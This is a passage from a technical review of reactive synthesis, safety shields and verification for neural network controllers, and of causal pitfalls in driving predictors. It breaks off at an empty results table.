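An engineer can't simply add this requirement to the list of guarantees, because it is not a property of single runs. Majumdar and colleagues give an example of two small game graphs that share an endless run, which cycles through three states and never reaches the state the environment needs. Only one graph has a way out of the cycle to that state, so only that graph is non-conflicting. Whether a graph meets the requirement depends on what other runs it allows, so the synthesis algorithm itself has to change.

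The standard algorithm computes the set of states from which the controller can win. With one set of goal states, Goal, and one set of states that the environment should keep visiting, Asm, the formula is

νZ. μY. νX. (Goal ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Asm ∩ Pre(X))

Pre(S) is the set of states from which the controller can force the next state to lie in S. The symbol μ marks a set that the algorithm grows from the empty set, and ν a set that it shrinks from the set of all states, in each case until the set stops changing. The three terms describe three kinds of winning state. In the first, the controller is at a goal and can carry on winning. In the second, it can force a step closer to a goal. In the third, the play is outside Asm and the controller can keep it there. The third term is meant to let the controller wait for the environment to bring the play into Asm, but it also covers a controller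 that stops the environment from ever doing so.

The new algorithm adds a fourth nested set, W, and changes the last term:

νZ. μY. νX. μW. (Goal ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Asm ∩ CondPre(W, X \ Asm))

CondPre requires that at least one move, by either player, leads into W, and that the controller can keep the play within W or X \ Asm. Since W grows outwards from states where the controller can make progress, each of its states has a finite route towards the goal. The controller chooses moves that shorten this route. It may still wait for the other robot, but it can no longer win by blocking that robot.

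The method is certain to produce non-conflicting strategies only if every run that meets the guarantees also meets the assumptions. If a run can meet the guarantees while violating an assumption, the algorithm adds that assumption to the controller's goals, so the controller becomes responsible for ensuring that it holds.

In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps grows with the square of the number of states for both the new algorithm and the standard one, but the new algorithm was slower in practice. When Majumdar and colleagues ran both on larger mazes, the standard algorithm blocked the other robot every time.

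| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm: states in strategy | Time | New algorithm: states in strategy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

Much of the difference in size arises because a robot that parks can be described in few states. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled one, so it could not be blocked. On the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm then needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, and the new one needed 6,000 states and 163 seconds. The times differed by a larger factor on the 63 × 2 maze, where the standard algorithm took 2 seconds and the new one took 54.

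The requirement also relies on what Majumdar and colleagues call a "maximally flexible" environment. Suppose the other robot must recharge in the lower left corner before it can go to the upper right. A non-conflicting controller may block the way to the charger while leaving the way to the upper right open. The model still contains a continuation that fulfils the assumptions, but the real robot can't follow it.

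### Checking the assumptions on their own

An engineer can also check for this problem before synthesis. An environment specification is well-separated if no controller can force the environment to violate its assumptions from any reachable state. To test this, the engineer keeps the assumptions, drops all the controller's safety rules and replaces its goal with "false", which nothing can satisfy. If the controller can still win from a reachable state, it must do so by making the assumptions fail. Theorem 1 has a similar role in theorem proving, where it requires that the environment stay free to make certain moves.

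The Spectra guide gives a small example with five assumptions about a vehicle that carries cargo between stations. One is that the vehicle always eventually finds a station, and another is that the station sensor does not change while the motor is stopped. Each is sensible by itself, but a controller can stop the motor between stations and never start it again. The sensor reading then has to stay the same, so the vehicle never finds a station. Spectra can compute a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem, here just these two. According to *Spectra* (2019), the paper that describes the language, the tool can also highlight such a set in the editor and compute a strategy that forces the violation.

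*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* reports almost the same fault in a real project. The 2016 case study assumed that the station reading stays constant while the forklift is stopped and that the forklift eventually leaves a station if it drives forward. The synthesised controller drove forward for one step and, if it was still at the station, stopped permanently. The developers found such behaviour by reading the controllers, but later controllers were too large to read.

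The well-separation check can raise false alarms. It ignores the controller's safety rules, so it may report a forcing strategy that those rules would forbid. A specification that fails the check can still produce a good controller, because the algorithm need not use the loophole.

### How often specifications fail the check

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran their check on 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation is a common problem.

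Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed ten pairs of students through a semester-long course on Spectra. The students wrote 88 specifications for patrolling robots, a robot vacuum cleaner and traffic lights. Six of the ten pairs reported trouble with non-well-separation. Unrealisability, where no controller exists, was more common and affected 12% of the specifications. But the tool reports an unrealisable specification immediately, whereas a non-well-separated one still yields a controller, and in many cases the students noticed the problem only after watching the controller run for a while. One pair found that its controller met none of its guarantees.

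Another team assumed that a robot's engine fault clears at the moment the robot reaches its base. But the environment sets the engine's state before the robot moves, so that state cannot depend on whether the robot is about to arrive. A controller could therefore break the assumption by driving to the base while the fault was active. The team fixed this by letting the fault clear one step later.

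The diagnostic tools helped with small specifications but worked poorly on large ones. One team asked for a strategy showing how a controller could force a violation and received one with more than 150 states, which the students found impossible to follow. Every team also found bugs in specifications that were realisable and well-separated, so passing the check did not prove that a specification was correct. The students were new to the method, so the figures are weak evidence about experts. However, more than half of the students already worked part-time as software engineers, and the tools would need to reach engineers like them.

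### Robot supervisors in 2026

In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) examined the problem in robot software. They synthesise supervisors, which choose a robot's next action after one such as "plan a path" or "grab an item" succeeds or fails. Their software writes the GR(1) specification from a description of the robot's abilities, passes it to slugs and turns the resulting strategy into a program the robot can run.

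They encoded each action in the specification either as its own yes-or-no variable ("one-hot") or as one value of a shared variable ("enumerated"). They also compared two ways of specifying retries after a failure, System-Goal and Fair-Outcome. An optional "pending memory" records that an action still has to be completed, so that an assumption about fair retries can cover the steps in between.

The six comparisons covered a basic and an extended coffee machine, a puzzle in which a farmer ferries animals and corn across two rivers, a simulated household robot with and without doors to open, and a quadcopter. No action can fail in the basic coffee machine, so that comparison provides evidence only about the encodings.

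Before synthesis, the software can run the well-separation check, which identifies the assumptions responsible for any failure and reports whether the controller can force a violation from the start or only from some later state. After synthesis, an auditor searches the strategy for breaches of the protocol between supervisor and robot, for deadlocks, and for traps (regions from which the robot can no longer reach its goal). If the well-separation check fails, the software only reports a diagnosis, but it will not build the controller if the auditor confirms a defect. This difference makes sense because the well-separation check finds what some controller could do, while the auditor examines the controller that the robot would run.

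Only one way of handling retries, System-Goal without pending memory, produced executable controllers with both encodings in all six comparisons within the tested budget. Fair-Outcome with pending memory sometimes produced strategies that slugs certified as winning but that could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. A user who relied on the certificate alone would have deployed a robot that could keep acting for ever without finishing its task.

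The choice of encoding mattered less. The enumerated version was usually faster to synthesise, but using fewer variables did not reliably produce a smaller controller. Conner and colleagues flew the quadcopter with controllers from both encodings. They recommend the enumerated encoding with System-Goal and no pending memory, followed by an audit of every strategy. The recommendation applies to one synthesis tool and a handful of tasks. The audit is also weaker than non-conflictingness, because it checks whether the robot can still reach its goal, not whether the environment can still fulfil its assumptions.

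### Forbid, diagnose or cooperate

The simplest rule would be to accept only specifications in which the environment can fulfil its assumptions whatever the controller does. A tool can test this by swapping the two roles and checking whether the environment has a winning strategy. No controller synthesised from such a specification can force the environment to break its assumptions, but Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. It would reject the maze specification, even though a good controller exists, because the other robot can reach its corners only if the controlled robot lets it through.

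Diagnosis keeps the existing algorithms and leaves the decision to the engineer. It is the easiest remedy to add to current tools, and an audit can catch a bad strategy before anyone runs it. But someone has to understand the diagnosis and repair the specification, which the students could not always do.

Cooperative methods, such as non-conflicting synthesis, change which controller the algorithm returns. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) describes how to synthesise "kind" controllers, which do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where the specification would allow it. It also presents faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

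Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, go further and rank controllers by how well they secure both the assumptions and the guarantees. One of their examples is an IT provider that must repair or replace a customer's broken computer, on the assumption that every roadblock on the way eventually clears. The provider can honour the contract by blocking the road itself and doing nothing. Sending a technician and leaving the road open ranks higher, and delivering a new computer ranks higher still, because the customer is then served even if the assumptions fail. Their algorithm finds a controller at the highest level the specification allows, and the controller moves to a higher level during operation if the environment's behaviour makes that possible. The algorithm accepts a much wider class of specifications than GR(1), but can take doubly exponential time in the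 worst case.

A controller has reason to cooperate with its environment, even though the game treats the environment as an opponent, because the two are often parts of the same machine. If one component stops another from working, the whole machine fails, even though the first component meets its specification. Blocking the environment does not necessarily help the controller's owner either. The parked robot in the maze defeats the other robot and still fails to patrol its own corners. Non-conflictingness requires little, because the controller only has to leave the environment a way to meet its assumptions, and the ranking of Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer puts correctness ahead of support for the environment.

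The objection holds when the controller is meant to obstruct its environment, as with a robot that guards a door against intruders. The engineer should then write "no intruder gets in" as a guarantee. Assuming instead that an intruder eventually gets in would only let the controller win without meeting its other guarantees.

Cooperation is harder to secure when the environment is a person. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It can guarantee a smooth flight only if the pilot's inputs are well behaved, but those inputs depend partly on the forces it applies. A standard controller could satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into erratic inputs. A non-conflicting controller must leave the pilot some sequence of inputs that fulfils the assumption, but it could still apply forces that would lead hardly any pilot to choose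 such a sequence.

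## Learned controllers checked against a proved safety rule

Engineers also train neural networks as controllers, but these are far too large to analyse by hand in a prover such as KeYmaera X. Instead, engineers usually write a control envelope, a rule defining which actions are safe in each state, and prove that every controller that obeys it stays safe forever. They then either verify before deployment that the network always obeys the rule, or check each action during operation and replace any that breaks it. In both cases the environment model matters only in the proof of the rule.

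### Verifying the network in advance

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the example of a car following another that drives at constant speed. The invariant requires that the gap is positive and that the rear car can avoid a collision by braking fully. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration only if the rear car will have room to brake one cycle later.

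A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved envelope into an arithmetic formula, here called "rule", that relates the current state to the chosen action. A network verifier then tries to prove

inv → rule

for the network's output in every state. If no state that satisfies the invariant leads to a forbidden action, Theorem 2 of the paper guarantees that the car is safe for an unlimited time with the network in place of the envelope. The verifier does not have to analyse the car's motion, because the proof of the envelope already covers it.

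The method found faults in one network, with four layers of 64 units, which chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. Some of these actions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds it satisfied the rule everywhere except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. They also tried four tools that analyse the network and car together, on 0.009% of the same states. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for a tenth of a second.

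Published networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft were safe in two of the eight cases checked, one for each previous piece of advice. The other six cases each contained between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with unsafe advice. In one example, the network advises a pilot to climb and then, during the climb, to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

### Overriding the network during operation

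A shield rejects or replaces unsafe commands while the system runs. Justified Speculative Control (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) extracts a shield from an envelope proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The learning agent may take only actions that the proof covers, so the protection also applies during training. The guarantee holds for the modelled environment.

A shield built on a fixed model must allow for the worst case, so it can be very cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends Fulton and Platzer's framework with shields that loosen as the agent learns about its surroundings. For example, a train on an unknown track must at first allow for the steepest possible descent. Noisy measurements of the slope then give tighter bounds, and averaging n equally weighted measurements divides the margin for noise by √n. Each bound has a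 small probability of being wrong, which the shield deducts from a total safety budget ε. Theorem 4.4 states that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the environment is "compatible" with the model.

The agent can learn which measurements to combine and when to use the budget. But it must choose without seeing the measured values, and it cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable measurements and loosen its own rule.

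Feng and colleagues compared agents that had no shield, an adaptive shield or a fixed shield. Returns are the average reward per episode at the end of testing.

| Task | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive | Return: fixed | Crashes without a shield (training / testing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a known type of hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 / 1.3 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 / 0 |
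| Train on regular tracks, high sensor noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 / 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 / 0.7 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 / 25.0 |

No agent with either shield crashed in training or testing. The shield never added more than 15% to the computing time for training.

In the aircraft task, the environment may cooperate, because an intruding aircraft may follow the collision avoidance rules and so also try to get out of the way. The shield treats the intruder as an adversary until measurements show that it complies, and only then permits gentler manoeuvres. This is a sensible way to use cooperation, but compliance is fixed in the model, whereas a real pilot may start or stop complying.

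### How the fault reaches the network

Both methods check that the network obeys the rule, without checking that the rule is safe in the real world. Suppose the environment model is friendly, and the proof of the rule succeeds because the model omits the dangerous runs. ModelPlex translates the rule faithfully, and the verifier confirms that the network obeys it. These results are all correct, but the final theorem combines them to certify an unsafe network. In the braking example, the faulty check allows an acceleration of 1.8 m/s² from a standstill 1 m behind a stalled lorry, and the corrected check refuses it. A network that chooses this acceleration could therefore pass under the faulty check and fail under the corrected one.

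A more thorough network verifier would not help, because the network does obey the rule. One proved rule can serve many networks. Teuber and colleagues analyse the physical system once and reuse the resulting formulas after every retraining. This saves a lot of work, but a fault in the rule affects every network checked against it.

Teuber and colleagues' aircraft results show that safety can depend heavily on the environment model. The two safe cases are safe against intruders in level flight, but when the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they found unsafe advice in both, even with a partial search.

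The car-following example has a similar weakness. If both cars travel at the same speed, the invariant holds for any positive distance between them, so the rule allows a car to follow 10 cm behind another on a motorway. This is safe indefinitely if the car in front never brakes. The example is a standard benchmark that nobody proposes to use for real driving, but a certificate for a real car could rest on the same assumption.

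Feng and colleagues' theorem requires the model to be "compatible", meaning that it allows every real response to a permitted action. A lorry that stays put when the model requires it to move breaks this condition, so the theorem does not cover this case. But none of the formulas the designer has to prove checks for compatibility. The designer must show that the controller always has a permitted action, but not that the environment does. The condition ρ that Selvaraj and colleagues add to a safety proof would help fill this gap.

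### Does training make a faulty rule more dangerous?

A rule that permits unsafe actions causes harm only if the controller takes them. A cautious driver who brakes early may never do so, but rewarding a network for speed encourages it to drive at the limit of what the rule permits. In the braking example, the faulty check never fails in the model above about 6.9 m/s, because the environment already keeps obstacles further away than the check requires. A network trained in that model would experience no collisions or interventions above this speed, so nothing in its training would teach it to slow down.

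The returns in the table partly support this argument. In all five tasks, agents got higher returns with the adaptive shield than with the fixed one, so they used the extra freedom. Removing the shield altogether clearly raised returns further only for the train on the hill, and it made little difference in the last two tasks. Agents therefore gain from a looser rule mainly when the old rule hindered the task.

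*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that can slip into lava in a small grid world. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training. With a shield, the permitted risk determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. If a faulty rule sets that distance too low, training on the reward may not correct the error.

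Other results point to different causes of failure. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not cope with unlikely gusts. This looks more like neglect of rare cases than a search for the limit. They also note that unsafe actions are most likely in states near the edge of the invariant, but any controller has the least room for error there.

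A shield can also leave the network with no influence. In one test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the system was perfectly safe, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action.

Retraining can push a network away from unsafe actions, as it did in the car-following example, but it can't remove a fault in the rule because it uses that rule to decide which actions are unsafe. A direct test would train some agents under the faulty check and others under the corrected one, then compare how often they collide with an obstacle that stays put. The argument is plausible, and the returns support it, but none of these experiments ran that test, so the size of the effect hasn't been measured here.

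### Monitors and late alarms

Engineers can also monitor a running system for departures from the proved model. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* (Mitsch, 2018) explains that ModelPlex compares observations at different times with the model's predictions. Solving the equations of motion during operation could be too slow, so ModelPlex does most of this work beforehand, as part of a proof, and leaves only arithmetic conditions on sensor values and control outputs to check during operation.

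Such a monitor can check the controller's proposed action before the system carries it out. If the action breaks the rule, a fallback such as full braking replaces it in time, as long as the rule is right. The monitor can also check whether the environment has behaved as the model allows, but only after the environment has acted.

Because of this delay, the monitor fails in the braking example. The faulty rule permits the acceleration, so the first check passes. The second check raises the alarm only after the lorry has failed to move, when the car can no longer stop. Selvaraj and colleagues add that a monitor might cause needless braking in the model with the unchallenged controller. That model assumes that the driving software never requests acceleration from a standstill, so an ordinary start would count as a violation.

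A monitor catches a violation in time if the fallback still works from the state the system is in when the alarm sounds. Suppose a car with the corrected check travels at 12 m/s. The proof assumes the car brakes at 3 m/s² and stops in 24 m, but the emergency brake reaches 4 m/s² and stops it in 18 m. If an obstacle 24 m away suddenly moves closer, breaking the proof's assumption about how obstacles move, the car can still stop in time if the obstacle moved 5 m, but not if it moved 7 m. The monitor can also reveal weak brakes during a gentle stop on an empty road, long before the car needs them in an emergency.

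*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an alarm needs a working backup and a condition for switching to it. The response must also be fast enough for the physical hazard. The same survey describes model predictive shielding, which checks before each action that a safe backup manoeuvre will still exist afterwards. This would stop the late-braking car if the prediction kept the lorry in place. If the prediction used the friendly environment model, the lorry would move aside there too, and the shield would allow the car to accelerate.

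### Deriving the rule from a game

An engineer can have an algorithm derive the safety rule from a game instead of writing it by hand. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model that lists the possible control actions and the physics, and fills in the conditions under which each action is safe. It uses hybrid games, in which two players make choices and the system moves continuously between those choices. One player represents the controller, and the other makes all the remaining choices.

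In their smallest example, the controller sets the velocity of a point to 1 or −1, and the opponent then decides how long the point moves. The controller wants the point to end up anywhere but 0. If the point starts at a negative position, the controller picks −1 and wins however long the point moves, and picking 1 works the same way from a positive position. If the point starts at 0, the opponent wins by letting no time pass. The controller can therefore win from every position except 0.

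For a train that can accelerate at A or brake at B and must not reach a point e, the game is

[((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)*] safe

The symbol ∩ means that the controller chooses the action. The opponent decides when the next control cycle starts, within a limit T, and how many cycles there are. The formula describes all positions and speeds from which the controller can stay safe forever.

The loop makes this formula hard to evaluate, so the algorithm simplifies the game. It allows the controller only to brake, and it replaces the repeated cycles with one long stretch of braking. The result is the strong invariant from the braking example, which says that the train has room to stop. The algorithm then asks when the train can accelerate for a whole cycle and still satisfy this condition at the end. The answer is the corrected check. (Both inequalities are strict here, because the train must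 not even reach e.)

The simplification is safe because it only takes options away from the controller. Kabra and colleagues require every simplified game to be at least as hard for the controller to win as the original, so the resulting rule may be too cautious but can't permit unsafe actions. In the train example, the simplification doesn't make the rule more cautious, because if constant braking can't keep the train safe, no other strategy can. When the controller has to switch between actions to stay safe, the algorithm can consider strategies with up to n switches.

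In the game, the opponent loses if an ordinary test fails, and the controller loses if a reversed test fails. In the faulty car model, the environment loses if the test that the car has room to stop fails, even though the car's own speed can cause the failure. CESAR prevents this mistake in its listed assumptions by requiring them to remain true after any available action. "The train has room to stop" does not meet this requirement, because accelerating can make it false. The algorithm has to derive it instead, as a condition that the controller must maintain.

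The protection is incomplete because the description of the physics may contain its own limits, such as a speed that never becomes negative, and these do not have to pass the same test. If a modeller wrote "there is always room to stop" as one of these limits, the modelled environment would again adapt in the controller's favour.

### When a proof on a simpler model carries over

Most models are simplifications, so engineers need to know when a result about a simple model also holds for a more detailed one. For a fixed system, a safety result carries over if the simple model includes every behaviour of the detailed one, because any failure in the detailed model would also appear in the simple one.

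That condition is too weak when an algorithm uses the simple model to choose a strategy. For example, at a crossing where a car goes or waits and a pedestrian crosses or stays, a simple model might merge the two decisions into a single choice between "clear" and "collision". This model still includes every real outcome. But if the algorithm gives the merged choice to the controller, the controller picks "clear", which a car can't bring about by itself. If the algorithm gives the choice to the environment, the controller always loses, even where braking would have worked, so the result is safe but unhelpful.

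Alternating simulation avoids the problem by keeping the two players' choices apart. For a controller that moves first, it requires the following in every pair of matching states:

for every controller action in the simple model, there is a real action such that, for every real response of the environment, there is a matching response in the simple model

The real and model states reached must match again, and an unsafe real state may match only an unsafe model state. The controller can then use its strategy from the simple model. It takes the real counterpart of each planned action, observes the response, finds the matching response in the model and continues from there. The strategy wins against every response in the model, so it also wins against every real one.

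A simple model may leave out some of the controller's real options or give the environment extra ones, but it must not give the controller extra options or leave out any of the environment's. A model that overstates braking power gives the controller an action it does not have. A model whose environment adapts in the controller's favour leaves out a real response, and the omission can depend on what the controller has just done.

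Engineers can also specify, for each action, how the surroundings must behave for it to be safe. In *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) build controllers from the specification alone and label each possible output with a "prophecy", a condition on the plant that makes the output safe. In their example, the controller has to match the plant's output without seeing it first, so it may output "true" only if the plant is about to do the same. Once engineers have a model of the actual plant, an algorithm checks the prophecies against it and selects the outputs. An action that relies on someone else giving way would be labelled with that condition. But the method needs a complete model of how the plant behaves, and a car can only predict what a pedestrian at the kerb will do.

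## Predictors that wrongly expect others to give way

A self-driving car usually predicts what other road users will do with a model trained on recordings of real traffic. Such a model can wrongly predict that others will give way, even if nobody wrote that assumption into it. Drivers in the recordings tend to merge when the car beside them is already slowing, so merging and yielding are correlated in the data. A planner, the software that compares possible manoeuvres, may use the model to predict the result of its own merge. It then treats the correlation as an effect of merging.

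### An invented merge

The counts in this example are invented. A camera records 1,000 occasions when a car on a slip road draws level with a car on the main road.

| Main-road driver at the start | Occasions | Merges | Merges where the main-road driver yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already slowing | 400 | 360 | 342 (95%) |
| Holding speed | 600 | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 352 (88%) |

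Among the merges the camera observed, the share that yields is

P(yield | merge) = 352/400 = 0.88

Now suppose a robot car merges every time, whatever the other driver is doing. It meets a slowing driver on 40% of occasions and one who holds speed on 60%, so the share becomes

P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.53

The vertical bar means "given that we observe". The notation do(...), from the theory of causality, means that someone imposes the action regardless of the circumstances that normally lead to it. A planner that uses the first figure plans for 12% of drivers not to yield, but 47% of the drivers the robot car meets will not yield.

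The second calculation assumes that slowing is the only thing that influences both drivers. A predictor that measures whether the other car is slowing would then give the right figure for each group, and the discrepancy would disappear. Real predictors track the speed of nearby cars, but human drivers also respond to cues that are missing from the data, such as eye contact or a wave.

A merge also takes several seconds, and a driver can back out halfway if the other car doesn't make room. A completed merge is therefore evidence that the other car made room during it. A predictor given the whole planned merge can treat the plan as the same kind of evidence and expect the other car to give way, even if its data about the present are perfect.

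*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) shows the effect of missing cues in a game with a tiger behind one of two doors. An agent that learned naively from recordings of a skilled, better-informed player overestimated its rewards and often opened the tiger's door. Recordings of a player who chose badly made the agent underestimate its rewards. Human drivers mostly choose their merges well, so in traffic the error is likely to be optimistic.

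### Predicting from the whole plan

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) developed a model that takes one car's planned trajectory and returns a probability distribution over the trajectories of others. They call this task conditional behaviour prediction. The training data covered 18 years of continuous driving. In 95% of the training samples, the model received one car's actual future as an input.

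On more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, this extra input cut the average distance error by about 10%, from 3.486 to 3.142. Some of the gain may come from real reactions and some from clues that one driver's future gives about the other's, but the error score cannot separate the two. Tolstaya and colleagues show a scene in which two cars in parallel lanes slow down because a traffic light changes, and they acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish correlation from causation. A planner that treated this prediction as causal would predict that its own braking would slow the neighbouring car.

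Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that planners need a different distribution. Let h₁, h₂, … be the successive states of a human-driven car and r₁, r₂, … those of the robot car, over T steps. The conditional prediction is

P(h₁…h_T | r₁…r_T) = product over t of P(h_t | h₁…h_{t−1}, r₁…r_T)

Every factor contains the robot car's entire plan, as if the human driver had learned it in advance. The interventional prediction gives the driver only what has already happened:

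P(h₁…h_T | do(r₁…r_T)) = product over t of P(h_t | h₁…h_{t−1}, r₁…r_{t−1})

Tang and colleagues compare the two in a simulation where both cars start 15 m from a collision point, the human car at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. A standard driving model with random noise controls the human car. The robot car accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. If the human car kept its speed, the cars would reach the collision point about a tenth of a second apart.

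In the conditional distribution, the human driver always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues imposed the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the driver sometimes did not yield, and drivers who did yield began to brake much later than in the conditional distribution. The results differ because the conditional distribution comes from a model in which both cars react to each other. In that model, if the robot car speeds up all the way to the collision point, the human driver has probably already given way.

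### A better score for the faulty model

Tang and colleagues then tested Trajectron++, a published predictor, on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving. They split the robot car's six-second future into three equal parts and used Shapley values to measure how much each part improved predictions for the first two seconds. A part's Shapley value is the average gain from including it, taken over all combinations of the other parts. In an interventional model, the last two parts should contribute nothing, because nobody can react to what has not happened yet.

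In the original model, the three parts contributed 0.0148, 0.0049 and 0.0044 to the reduction in average distance error. The last two, which came from the robot car's later movements, made up nearly 40% of the total, although the values varied widely between scenes. The leak came through a component that summarised the whole plan before the prediction began. Blocking that input changed the contributions to 0.0053, 0.0000 and 0.0000.

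The repair worsened the model's score from 1.61 to 1.77, on a measure based on the likelihood of the true trajectory, where lower is better. A version without the robot car's future scored 1.86, so almost two-thirds of the apparent benefit had come from the leak. Nobody intervened in the recorded traffic, so its outcomes follow the conditional distribution, and a model that learns that distribution does better on a test of accuracy alone. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks admit only models whose later Shapley values are close to zero.

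That requirement stops information from flowing backwards in time, but it does not supply missing cues, such as a wave from another driver. A repaired model may still learn to infer from the first half-second of a merge that the other driver has probably waved the car in. If the robot car starts merging without a wave, that inference is wrong.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks still typically evaluate predictions that ignore the robot car's planned motion, so they test neither version. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) describes a "prediction-intervention mismatch" and warns that adding an action to a model's inputs is not enough to identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took. In *CaFe*, Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) found a related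 leak in simulated test traffic, where cars react to another car's private instructions before it has visibly moved.

Recent planners often use SMART, a predictor that generates the movements of all vehicles in short steps. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) overwrite the robot car's predicted movement with the planned one after each half-second step. They call this exact conditioning, but each step depends only on earlier ones, so the overwriting is an intervention in the sense of Tang and colleagues.

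A driving policy without a separate predictor can make the same errors. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that altering three learned policies' internal predictions of a surrounding car changed the policies' own plans in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases.

Predicting step by step does not guarantee caution. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) built several planners on SMART and tested them in simulated traffic with both cooperative and uncooperative drivers. Three of the comparison planners accounted for how other drivers might react to the robot car. When merging from a slip road, they collided in 15%, 20% and 25% of runs because they overestimated how readily the approaching driver would yield. A planner that ignored these reactions collided in 10%.

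### Mistaking luck for skill

A related fault arises when a method chooses actions by assuming success and working out which actions would probably have led to it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how this happens in a framework that treats control as a problem of inference. The framework adds a yes-or-no variable for whether each step is "optimal", with a probability equal to the exponential of the reward. It then infers the actions on the condition that every step was optimal. If the outcome of an action is uncertain, the value of taking action a in state s becomes

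Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a crash worth −100. Its ordinary expected value is −50, but the formula gives about log ½, or −0.69, which is higher than the value of a safe action worth −5. Making the crash ten times worse would hardly change the result, because it depends almost entirely on the probability of avoiding the crash.

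Assuming success also changes the modelled surroundings. By Bayes' rule,

P(s′ | s, a, success) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp V(s′)

The factor exp V(s′) makes the crash almost impossible in the model, though its real probability is still one half. The test in the late-braking car's proof had a similar effect when it deleted the runs in which the obstacle was too close. Levine calls the behaviour that exp V(s′) produces risk-seeking and describes a variational version of the method that restores the ordinary average over next states.

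Sequence models can make this mistake without any explicit inference. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recordings which action usually accompanied a given total reward, or return. The user then requests a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, one of which always pays 1 while the other two are gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded player chose at random, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 used this gamble. A model that imitates those runs therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

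⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17

More data would not help, since the model reproduces the successful runs correctly. Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached it does not change the probabilities of the environment's moves. To fix the problem, they group recorded runs so that the group label does not help predict the environment's random moves, and train the model on each group's average return. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised the best result from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

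*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in driving. In its simplest test, a car follows another that brakes hard at the last moment in half the runs and speeds away in the rest, with no advance sign of which it will do. A Decision Transformer set to aim for the highest recorded return crashed every time the lead car braked.

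Villaflor and colleagues' own method learns one model of the car's possible behaviours and another of the world's possible responses. It simulates every combination, at most 256, and selects the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. They also tested the methods in the CARLA driving simulator, in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town and on a broader set of routes called Leaderboard.

| Method | Braking car: runs without a crash | Unfamiliar town: successful runs | Leaderboard: driving score | Leaderboard: collisions per km |
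|---|---|---|---|---|
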